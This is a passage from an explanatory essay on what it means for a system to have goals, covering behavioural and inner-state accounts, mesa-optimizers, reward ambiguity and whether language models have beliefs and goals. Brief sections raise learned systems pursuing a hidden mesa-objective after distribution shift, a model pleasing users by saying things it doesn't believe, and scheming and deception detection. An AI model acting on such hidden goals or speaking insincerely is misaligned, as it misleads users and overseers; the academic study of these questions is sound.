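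The score also depends on which variables we define the utility function over. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over other variables, such as where the agent ends up. The score applies only to the situations in which someone measures it. In the training mazes, where the doors are the only red things, the maze agent scores the same for reaching doors as for reaching red things.

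### Consistent readings

The inventor and the rain dancer are easier to describe if we ask whether a system's behaviour is *consistent* with certain beliefs and goals, without asking whether the beliefs are true or whether they give the best predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this for machines whose inner workings are known. ("POMDP" stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world.) Each input changes the machine's inner state, and the state determines the output. An interpretation assigns to every inner state a belief about some hidden part of the world, in the form of a probability distribution. It is consistent if two conditions hold:

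- Whenever an input changes the inner state, the new state's belief is what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the old belief and the input.
- The output is always the best action for that belief, given some reward function.

They give an example in which the inner state is a single number $m$ between 0 and 1. In most states, the machine gives output 2, and if it then receives input 1, it changes $m$ to

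$$\frac{9}{5} - \frac{72}{5m + 60}.$$

If $m$ was 0.5, it becomes 0.648. Nothing here looks like a belief. But now read $m$ as the probability that some hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. In the problem that they use to interpret the machine, output 2 leads to a hidden value of 1 with probability 0.5 if it was 1 before, and 0.4 if it was 2. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.45. Input 1 then arrives with probability 0.9 if the hidden variable is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2, so Bayes' rule gives

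$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648.$$

The machine's arithmetic is the same as the reasoning of someone who holds this belief. The hidden variable doesn't have to exist, because consistency depends only on the machine and its interpretation. The interpretation can therefore apply to a rain dancer whose model of the weather is wrong. But the conditions are very strict, since an agent must update exactly by Bayes' rule and always act optimally, which real animals presumably don't.

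McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute goals to a system using only its outward behaviour. They suppose that a theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist imagines an environment with a success signal that the system can't see, and asks whether the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success. If it does, the theorist may treat the system as believing it is in this environment and wanting that success.

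This leads to an odd rule for updating beliefs. Suppose you need to succeed only once, and you have sent a message that has a 90 per cent chance of having arrived. You can now take an action that helps only if the message arrived, or one that helps only if it didn't. You should take the second, because if the message arrived you have already succeeded. You therefore act as if you were certain that it was lost. McGregor and colleagues show that a theorist can always update the beliefs of an optimal system this way, by applying Bayes' rule to both what the system has observed and the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*, because what the system seems to believe depends partly on what it wants.

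They also show that consistency alone rules out very little, because every system has at least a trivial reading of this kind. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, then anything it does is optimal. A stricter requirement is that there be an environment in which the system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour. They prove that deterministic systems, and only those, meet this requirement. For any deterministic system, one can define an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A random system never meets the requirement, because if its behaviour is optimal, so is at least one of the deterministic behaviours it mixes together.

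If consistency is all that matters, there is therefore as much reason to attribute a goal to a falling stone as to a chess computer. The more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions on these grounds whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents as Orseau and colleagues propose. Their partial answer is that an observer can give strange goals very little weight. But then separating agents from devices depends largely on the weights, which the behaviour alone doesn't determine. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may help explain why.

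### Language models

*Interpretationism* is a family of views on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald apply it to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They start from the idea that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, only passes on what people have written. They think this idea can explain why a model's new sentences mean something, because the words may inherit their meaning from human text.

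New names for new things are harder to explain. Suppose a model writes a poem, calls it "Copper Gate", and then answers questions about "Copper Gate". Nobody had used the name for this poem before, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier text. The name's reference is easy to explain if the model intended to name the poem. An interpretationist can accept this explanation without first finding an intention inside the network. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and they make no claim about whether language models are conscious or intelligent.

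The strength of this argument depends on the rival explanations. One is that the model continues the text as a certain kind of writer would. This also predicts that it will use the new name correctly, but on this account the intention belongs to an imagined writer, and a different prompt could produce a writer with different aims. It might then be best to attribute goals to the character in a particular conversation rather than to the whole network. MEG doesn't help much here. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a language model's score for its own text would be largely uninformative. It would be more useful to measure something outside the text, such as whether a program the model is repairing ends up working.

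### The lookup table

Suppose someone replaces a chess program with a giant table that lists a move for every possible course of the game. The table always gives the same move as the program, so on any account based on behaviour, both have the same goals. But it seems wrong to say that the table wants to win. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar objection with an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply.

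Dennett would probably accept that the table has the goal. An opponent has as much reason to expect strong moves from it as from the program, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of its moves than the table itself. Bennett's condition gives the same result, because no common mechanism explains why the entries are all good moves. In this respect the table is more like the animal that looks for food than like the thermostat.

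He could add that no such table will ever exist. If the opponent has about 30 possible moves each turn, a table for games of 40 moves needs about $30^{40}$, or $10^{59}$, entries, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Any real system that plays chess this well must therefore choose its moves by some more compact method. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. It is far too small to be a table of every game, and the easiest way to describe its play is to say that it wants to win.

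This second reply creates a problem for an account that was supposed to depend only on behaviour. It treats good play as convincing evidence of a goal because only certain kinds of machinery could produce such play, which suggests that the machinery matters. Small tables can also easily exist. An agent with a list of turns for each of fifty training mazes would reach the door in all fifty, as would an agent that looks for doors. An observer who has seen only those mazes has no reason to expect the two agents to differ, but the list is useless in a new maze.

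If we accept that the table has the goal, goals also become less useful for predicting what will happen if we change a system, which is often what we want them for. Suppose we want the chess player to lose on purpose, so that a child can win. In a program that searches for moves leading to a win, we could reverse the test for a win, and all its moves would change to suit the new aim. In the table, we would have to rewrite the entries one by one.

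## Goals as inner states that select actions

On the fifth account, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents a result and helps produce its behaviour. The chess program therefore has the goal of winning, because it chooses its moves using a test for winning. The table that gives the same moves has no goal.

This view makes unreachable goals easy to understand. The inventor with her magnets has an inner state that represents perpetual motion, and a state can represent something that doesn't exist, as a drawing of a unicorn does.

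### Mayr's evolved programs

Ernst Mayr gave a biological version of this account. In an interview for Web of Stories, he mentions a stone that falls to the floor and a piece of red-hot iron that cools to room temperature. He calls these processes *teleomatic* because universal laws determine where they end. A *teleonomic* process is directed towards a goal, as when a salmon returns to its stream or a bacterium moves to an area with more oxygen. As Okasha explains, Mayr thought that an evolved program guides every teleonomic process. The program, which is mainly a set of instructions in DNA, encodes the end point and exists before the process starts, so no future event has to cause a present one. Mayr also allowed for "open" programs, which learning can modify, and thought that they underlie most complex animal behaviour.

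Requiring a program excludes the marble in the bowl without Nagel's orthogonality condition, because the marble has no program. But Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure, and he pointed out that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. His main objection was that nobody can see the program that controls a salmon, yet we can still tell that the salmon is heading for its stream. He concluded that we must be judging by its behaviour.

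Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. A doctor may recognise flu by its symptoms, but the virus is what makes it flu. He also rejects Mayr's view, because the genome isn't a fixed set of instructions. Whether a gene is active often depends on triggers in the environment, so there is no good reason to single out the genes as what starts and steers the process.

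He thinks we could keep the idea of an inner state that represents the end point and helps explain how the process works. In the simplest case, the system compares this state with its actual state and changes the actual state to match. Cognitive science already relies on representations, so this idea is in better standing than that of a genetic program. It also covers deliberate human action, because conscious thoughts about a goal are one kind of representation.

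Okasha claims that if supposedly goal-directed processes share anything deeper than a reliable end point, the best candidate is an inner representation of that end point. He doesn't claim that all such processes work this way. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its stream by quite different mechanisms.

### What makes an inner state stand for a goal

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes mental representations as things inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often outside it. A state can cause a result without standing for it. For example, a muscle contracts when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, and oxygen spreads through the body when the heart contracts. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) calls such states *triggers*. Describing them as commands to contract a muscle or deliver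 oxygen adds nothing to the causal explanation.

The philosopher Fred Dretske explained representation in terms of information. Smoke carries information about fire because, in normal conditions, there is no smoke without fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the theory, a state carries the information that something is the case if the state guarantees it, given certain background conditions. The theory fits perceptions better than goals, because wanting coffee doesn't guarantee that there will be coffee.

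Dretske's account of how perceptions can be wrong also helps explain how a goal can go unmet. He held that a state represents what it carried information about while the creature was learning, so the state can later occur when that thing isn't there. Similarly, what a goal state represents could depend on what it brought about in the past, even if it fails to bring that about now.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, works out a view of this kind. It starts from *task functions*, which are results that a system produces reliably in varying circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised. An inner state R can then have two kinds of content:

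- *Directive* content, "bring about C", if R's producing C helps explain how the system performs its task functions.
- *Descriptive* content, "C is the case", if C's being the case when R occurs helps explain this, by a route that doesn't depend on R's producing C.

A represented goal needs directive content, but the same state can also have descriptive content. The brain's command to raise the right arm is directive. Before any sensation from the arm arrives, the brain also uses this command to tense muscles in the legs and pelvis, which keeps the body balanced. When used this way, the command describes the arm as about to go up.

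Shea gives another, partly imagined example involving a rat's place cells, brain cells that are each active when the rat is in a particular spot. Suppose a rat following a route activates the cell for the next spot, and moves to reduce the difference between that cell's activity and the activity of the cell for its present spot. The same cell then serves as a target before the rat reaches the spot and as a description of the rat's location once it is there.

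Ward adds that a state represents an outcome only if it could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead the monkey to grasp with different combinations of fingers and from different hand positions. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Citing the goal explains why the outcome stays the same while the movements vary.

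The state must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes in it lead to small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep us balanced while we throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because we need balance for many other actions.

Ward's test is close to Nagel's plasticity, which is a whole system's ability to reach an outcome in different ways, but Ward applies it to a particular state inside the system. A bacterium uses its flagellum, a whip-like tail, both to reach food and to escape danger, but this doesn't show that anything inside the bacterium represents food or safety.

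Ward's and Shea's theories probably disagree about the maze agent. Suppose one state inside the agent leads it to red things by whatever turns each maze requires. On Ward's theory, which goes by what the state can now cause, the state represents reaching red things. On Shea's theory, its content is arguably "reach a door", because training stabilised the state for leading the agent to doors. Functions raised the same problem, and placing the goal inside the system solves it only if we also ignore history when deciding what the state represents.

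### Search by an explicit objective

One definition that leaves history out comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it outputs. A network would qualify if it predicted the results of several plans and picked the one whose predicted result best matched a goal represented in the network. This goal is called a mesa-objective if training produced the network. They stress that the network itself runs the search, so the definition doesn't imply a second agent hidden inside it.

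"Risks from Learned Optimization" contrasts the mesa-objective with the *behavioural objective*, the goal a system appears to pursue. It defines the behavioural objective as what perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to do whatever it does, but a brick doesn't represent any goal.

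Behaviour that seems goal-directed can also look planned when it isn't. Okasha describes the Portia spider, which makes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even if it loses sight of the prey on the way. Experiments show that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its view, although it seems to study the ground before it sets off.

An optimizer appears to pursue a goal because it represents one internally and uses it to select actions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect such a system to keep pursuing its mesa-objective after a distribution shift, however it scores on the base objective. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that it isn't clear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

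Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, thinks search is neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed. An agent could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, and we wouldn't say it was pursuing a goal. A reader replied that we can exclude such cases by requiring that the criterion not depend on what the actions are called. Shah also thinks search by a stored goal isn't necessary, because many people are goal-directed although no goal is "baked into the brain" for choosing their actions. This second example is more controversial, since a defender of the inner-state account would say people do have inner states that select their actions, even if those states don't look like a line of code.

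### How explicit the goal has to be

It isn't obvious what "explicitly represented" requires. One possible test, based on Flint's idea of retargetability, is whether changing one inner state would redirect the whole system to a different result.

A car's cruise control passes this test, as a thermostat does, because changing its stored speed from 100 to 80 changes what the car does on every hill. But it sets the throttle by applying a fixed rule to the difference between the stored and actual speeds. It doesn't search, because it never predicts what would happen if it opened the throttle.

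A maze agent trained by Q-learning chooses each step by looking up a learned value for every option and taking the highest, but none of these values represents the door it is heading for. Suppose a corridor leads to the door in three steps, with values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If we want the agent to stay away from the door and change the last value to 0, it will still walk right up to the door, because the first two values have not changed. The values summarise how useful each step was for getting reward, but do not record what the reward was for.

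Other value functions are more complicated. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a program that calculates its values partly by searching through a tree of possible futures. Like simpler value functions, it gives a number for each action, so we have to look at how it calculates those numbers to see that it plans.

The program that stacks blocks is the clearest case, since it has a replaceable goal condition and a search that uses it. Shea discusses a more brain-like example, Chris Eliasmith's spiking-neuron model, which solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs. The model represents both the current and target arrangements by how the discs are placed relative to each other, and uses these representations to work out which disc to move when.

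Suppose we run the block planner on thousands of arrangements and train a network to give the same first moves. If this works, the network will stack blocks as the planner would, but it will use fixed responses learned from the results of the planner's search. It has no goal condition to edit, so we would have to retrain it to get a different tower. We could also train a network on many goal conditions and supply the condition as an input. That network would be easy to redirect, but it might still not search.

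A system can have an explicit target or search among options without doing both. Hubinger and colleagues require both, which makes sense if the worry is that a system will find new and extreme ways to achieve something. But this seems too strict as a general definition of having a goal. A chess player who plays a familiar opening from memory is still trying to win, presumably because she has winning in mind and would start calculating if her opponent did something odd. This is a reason to require a represented goal but not constant search.

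### Structure or behaviour

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a definition of goal-directedness should mention inner structure. Shah compares two noughts and crosses programs, one that works out its moves from the rules and one that looks them up in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, and then only the first adapts. Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. This definition is about behaviour, although the two programs behave differently because of their structure.

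Adam Shimi argued that we want to know whether AI systems have goals mainly because this helps us predict whether they will be safe, and that safety depends on what they do. Shimi concluded that two systems are equally goal-directed if they would behave identically in every possible situation, whatever is inside them. On this view, a system's code is often our only evidence about its behaviour, but it isn't part of the definition of goal-directedness.

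We can use goals to predict behaviour without defining them by behaviour. Doctors use diseases to predict symptoms, but they don't have to define a disease by its symptoms, because the disease causes them. Goals may likewise be among the causes of behaviour. Richard Ngo's description of goal-directed systems is partly structural, because it requires them to consider many possible plans and choose between them by the value of the outcomes. People who prefer structural definitions can reply that two real systems that behaved the same in every situation would almost certainly work in much the same way, so we will probably never have to decide a case where the behaviour matches but the inner workings differ.

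*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* treats behavioural and "mechanistic" goal-directedness as parallel ideas; the latter concerns how an agent represents and uses its goal. It draws an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads from one state to exactly one next state, while a nondeterministic one may allow several. Any nondeterministic automaton can be translated into a deterministic one that accepts the same strings, so we can't tell which kind a machine is just from the strings it accepts, even though the two kinds work differently.

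*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* takes a softer position. Shimi still cares most about a range of behaviours, such as seeking things that would be useful for almost any goal, but argues that a structural definition can help identify that range because it limits how a system can behave.

Much of this disagreement arises because "behaviour" can mean everything a system would do in any situation or only what an observer might have seen it do. The two programs differ in their complete behaviour because they would play differently under other rules, so Shimi's original view can also distinguish them. However, they play identically in any ordinary game an observer might have watched. Nobody sees the complete behaviour of a complicated system, so both sides have reason to look inside it. They disagree about whether they would find the goal there or only evidence of it. Rajcic and Søgaard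 doubt that either observing behaviour or probing inner states can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Whether language models qualify

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which they think require both inner representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. Inner states must carry information, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and come from a process like selection.

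The main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate program that tries to read information from a model's inner activity. The probe identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, so the activity carries information about the board. A probe could also pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers edited the activity to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

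Evidence for the other conditions comes from different models. GPT-4's judgements of whether an object was a mop depended more on the object's shape and how someone used it than on why someone had made it, as people's judgements do. After seeing examples that matched numbers to shades of red, GPT-3 could work out which numbers matched shades of blue. This suggests that its representations of colours are related to each other in roughly the way the colours are.

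This is a good argument that language models represent things, but the representations it identifies are descriptive, and a model can have those without having a goal. Othello-GPT, which learned to make legal moves, represents where the pieces are, but nothing in these results suggests that it represents winning.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of goals in what models do. They answer the worry that a language model only produces text by pointing out that people also do many things by writing, and that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for instance, could pick out a bag of crisps and fetch it with a robotic limb. They also discuss the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 proposed more generous splits if it had previously been the responder. They think this suggests planning, but it isn't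 clear that becoming more generous was a means to anything.

They think instability is the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see the model as using different means to reach the same end. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. Another is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it in different ways in different conversations. If so, the model may say things it doesn't believe.

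The second reply is hard to test by behaviour alone, because almost any answer might please somebody. On the inner-state account, we can at least look for a state that is present in different conversations and steers what the model does in all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein think this account makes the question easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's inner activity. They wrote in 2024 about models that are now old, and found the evidence inconclusive.

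### Simple organisms and diffuse goals

The main objection to the account is that it excludes too much. Nagel complained that it can't make sense of goals in organisms without beliefs and intentions, in parts of organisms, or in machines. For example, a tadpole reliably develops into a frog, but nothing in its genes closely resembles a desire to become one. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead treat goals as temporary *attractors*, patterns that an organism's sensing and movement tend towards and that help maintain the organism as a whole. On such an account, an organism could have a goal without a separate state that stands for it.

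Okasha replies that representations don't have to be conscious, and that parts of an organism can represent things the organism is unaware of. Shea describes how the brain may control a movement by predicting its result, comparing the prediction with a desired state, and correcting the movement before any sensory feedback arrives. This works without anyone thinking about the desired state, so fairly simple animals could represent goals too.

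It is less clear that this helps with the tadpole. Some philosophers think genes represent the traits they help produce, but this is more controversial than saying that brain states represent things. If we count anything that reliably leads to a result as representing it, the account no longer excludes anything. Ward, by contrast, wants us to attribute directive content much more sparingly.

A defender of this account can also accept that some bacteria and all developing tadpoles lack goals in this sense. Their parts would still have functions, and they would still correct their course after a disturbance. Mayr made a similar distinction, reserving the term "purposive behaviour" for cases in which an animal mentally represents its goal. But the account can lead to surprising conclusions about people. The ethologist David McFarland, who apparently didn't believe in mental representations,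 concluded that not even human behaviour is goal-directed.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, such as the block planner, the goal is separate from the reasoning that serves it. In a messy system, the two are tangled together, and there may be no single place where we could find or replace the goal. People seem to be messy in this way, which may be what Shah had in mind.

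On this account, many neurons could still represent a goal together, as long as changing their joint activity would redirect the behaviour. Suppose a woman takes the stairs, skips dessert and goes to bed early. If she does all three out of concern for her health, she will probably take up something like swimming when she learns that the stairs are bad for her knees. If these are just habits from childhood, she may give up the stairs without replacing them. In that case, the account implies that she doesn't have the goal of staying healthy, even though her behaviour has suggested it for years. Most people are probably somewhere in between, with a concern for their health that controls only some of their habits, so they have the goal only to some degree.

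## The view that goals depend on the description chosen

The accounts so far disagree about what makes it true that a system has a goal, but on most of them it is something about the system or its history. Sceptics instead hold that whether a system has a goal, and which one, depends partly on how someone chooses to describe it, and that other choices would be just as correct. Dennett partly agrees, since he accepts that two theories of what Ella wants may be equally good. The mathematics of rewards suggests that such ties are very common.

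### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The reward that gives 0 for everything is always one of them, because under it every policy is equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the zero reward still fits after any number of experiments.

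Another reward function gives 1 whenever the system does what it actually does, and 0 otherwise. A rock that lies still maximises this reward, and so does a creature that just twitches on the ground, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

These two rewards are easy to dismiss because they don't predict anything. The zero reward allows every behaviour, and nobody can write down the other one without already knowing what the system will do. But there are also alternatives that look like ordinary goals. Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays where it is or moves to the other room. It gets 1 for a step that ends in B and 0 for a step that ends in A, and a reward counts half as much for each step it has to wait ($\gamma = 0.5$). Its best policy is to go to B and stay there. Now add an extra term to the reward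 for each step:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the room where the step starts, $s'$ is the room where it ends, and $\Phi$ is a *potential*, a function that assigns a number to each room. We can choose any numbers, so let $\Phi(A) = 4$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −2 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3 |
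| Move from B to A | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

The best policy is still to go to B and stay there. Someone who saw only the last column would think that the mouse prefers A, because from either room a step that ends in A earns more than one that ends in B. A mouse that stays in B forever earns $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. If it moves to A instead, it earns 2 at once, but its best next move is to go straight back, which is worth $-3 + 0.5 \times 2 = -2$. Waiting one step before leaving is worth −3. The trip to A is therefore worth only $2 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 1$.

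The added terms make no difference because they cancel. The mouse receives $\gamma\Phi$ when it enters a room and pays $\Phi$ for the same room one step later, when payments count only $\gamma$ times as much. Over the whole future, only the first payment is left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

This depends on where the mouse starts but not on what it does.

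Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal, and that the only other change with this guarantee in every environment is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Klassen (2016), in a lecture also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of what can go wrong with other changes. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

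So behaviour does rule out many rewards. A defender of objective goals can also say that the two columns of rewards describe the same goal. The same actions are best under both columns however the rooms are connected, as long as the discount stays the same, and the mouse's possible futures from any room come in the same order. The difference is like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a goal is a ranking of whole futures, the mouse has only one, though we can't identify it from the reward for a single step.

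### What the best choice leaves open

Other ambiguities are more serious. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out exactly how much an optimal policy reveals about its reward. We can give each state any value we like, then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve that value and all others fall short by any amount. So if we see a mouse choose cheese over water, we can infer which it prefers but not by how much.

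An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its goals than one that always chooses the best action, if the mistakes follow a known pattern. For example, if it chooses an action less often the more reward it would lose by doing so, the frequency of its mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only ambiguities left in this case are potential terms and changes that leave the average reward for each action the same.

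The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if we only want to know what is best in the same environment, but it can matter in a new one. Suppose the mouse's reward includes a penalty of 100 for trying to stay in B and sliding into A. The mouse never slides on a dry floor, so the penalty doesn't affect what it does. If the floor becomes icy, a mouse with this penalty will stop trying to stay in B, while a mouse without it may carry on as before. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, then wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, we can infer essentially nothing from the old behaviour about the rewards that now matter.

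The result limits what an observer can learn about the mouse's goal from one environment. It doesn't show that the mouse has no definite goal on the dry floor, because the two mice have different rewards and would behave differently on ice. A sceptic needs the stronger claim that there is nothing more to learn about the goal.

### Goals and mistakes

All this assumes we know how well the agent pursues its goal. If we don't, the ambiguity gets much worse. A mouse that looked only one step ahead and had the new rewards from the table would go to A and stay there, and so would a far-sighted mouse that liked A.

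Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into policies and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair fits the agent's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because some planner turns it into $\pi$. For a chess player who loses to stronger opponents, the possibilities include these:

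| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks a few moves ahead and misses the rest |
| Nothing | Makes these moves regardless of what she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Does whatever is most rewarding at once |
| To lose | Gets everything the wrong way round, apart from the errors in the first row |

We would normally say that the first description is right because the others are far-fetched, and we might hope to justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They show that, by this measure, the odd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

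1. Given any pair that fits, a short extra instruction computes the policy, by applying the planner to the reward.
2. Given the policy, another short instruction writes down the pair in the second row or the third.
3. So these pairs are never much longer than the simplest pair that fits.

The last row needs only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so it is about as simple as the first. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to win or to lose.

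They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the odd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible description of these people has to separate how much of each bid came from liking the chocolate and how much from the digits, and explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the bids. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a sensible description needs information that isn't in the behaviour.

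The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, can be written as short programs. Ordinary languages seem to meet this requirement.

More observation wouldn't settle what the player wants, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows her complete policy. Asking her wouldn't settle it either, because answering is also behaviour, and a planner that always acts against its own goals could produce the wrong answer. Appealing to natural selection doesn't help, because an animal that wanted to starve and reliably failed would have as many offspring as one that wanted to eat.

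People nevertheless often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

This is the sceptic's best argument, but it concerns what we can infer from behaviour. A player who wants to win and a player who wants to lose might work differently inside even if they behave identically, and that would be a real difference between them. Someone who defines goals by behaviour alone can't give this reply. They must either make assumptions about rationality, as Dennett does when he starts by treating the system as a rational agent, or accept that "wants to win" and "wants to lose" are equally correct.

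This problem arises in practice with language models. When someone without their keycard says they left it at home, we infer that they believe it is there by assuming they want to be helpful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that for most animals we can guess the goals, such as feeding or fleeing, and use them to work out the beliefs. With language models, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Several combinations of the two may then predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, and there may be no fact about which one the model has.

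### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the sceptical argument from goals to agency in general. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging each of these requires a prior choice:

- Boundary: when a person uses a stick to feel the way, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
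- Source of action: a bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall. A causal test for the difference gives answers that depend on which variables we put in the model, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle for setting such goals aside.
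- Adaptation: a fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts in one sense. In another sense it doesn't, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

They call the four choices together a *reference frame* and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work.

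This is a good argument that a question such as "does this thermostat have a goal?" is incomplete. But Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, and this doesn't follow. A map-maker has to choose a scale, but some scales are useless for walkers. Abel and colleagues mention that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain, and say it is still unclear which principles for choosing are defensible.

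A question can have an objective answer within a frame even if the choice of frame is arbitrary. A passenger's speed is 0 relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, whatever anyone's opinion. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this view of agents. It defines an agent relative to a choice of variables, time spans and a policy for maintaining the system, but treats these choices as part of saying which system we mean. People can then compare two systems objectively if they make the same choices for both. Similarly, the score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is a fact about the behaviour once someone has chosen the variables and the utility function.

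The maze agent shows how this can resolve an apparent disagreement. The trained network goes to red things, while the network and its training process together adapt to reach doors. Both statements can be true because they describe different systems.

Physicists have exact rules for converting measurements from one reference frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Nobody has yet given such rules for agency, so two people who use different frames may not be able to tell whether they disagree.

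### Cheese, black holes and wanting

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that even a careful choice of definitions makes goal-directedness objectively measurable. In one of their variations on the mouse that looks for cheese, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to collect black holes then behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about things a system can't affect should give such a mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how we model the case. The mouse's choices lead it through different positions, and we have to decide whether those differences count as affecting the outcome it is supposed to want.

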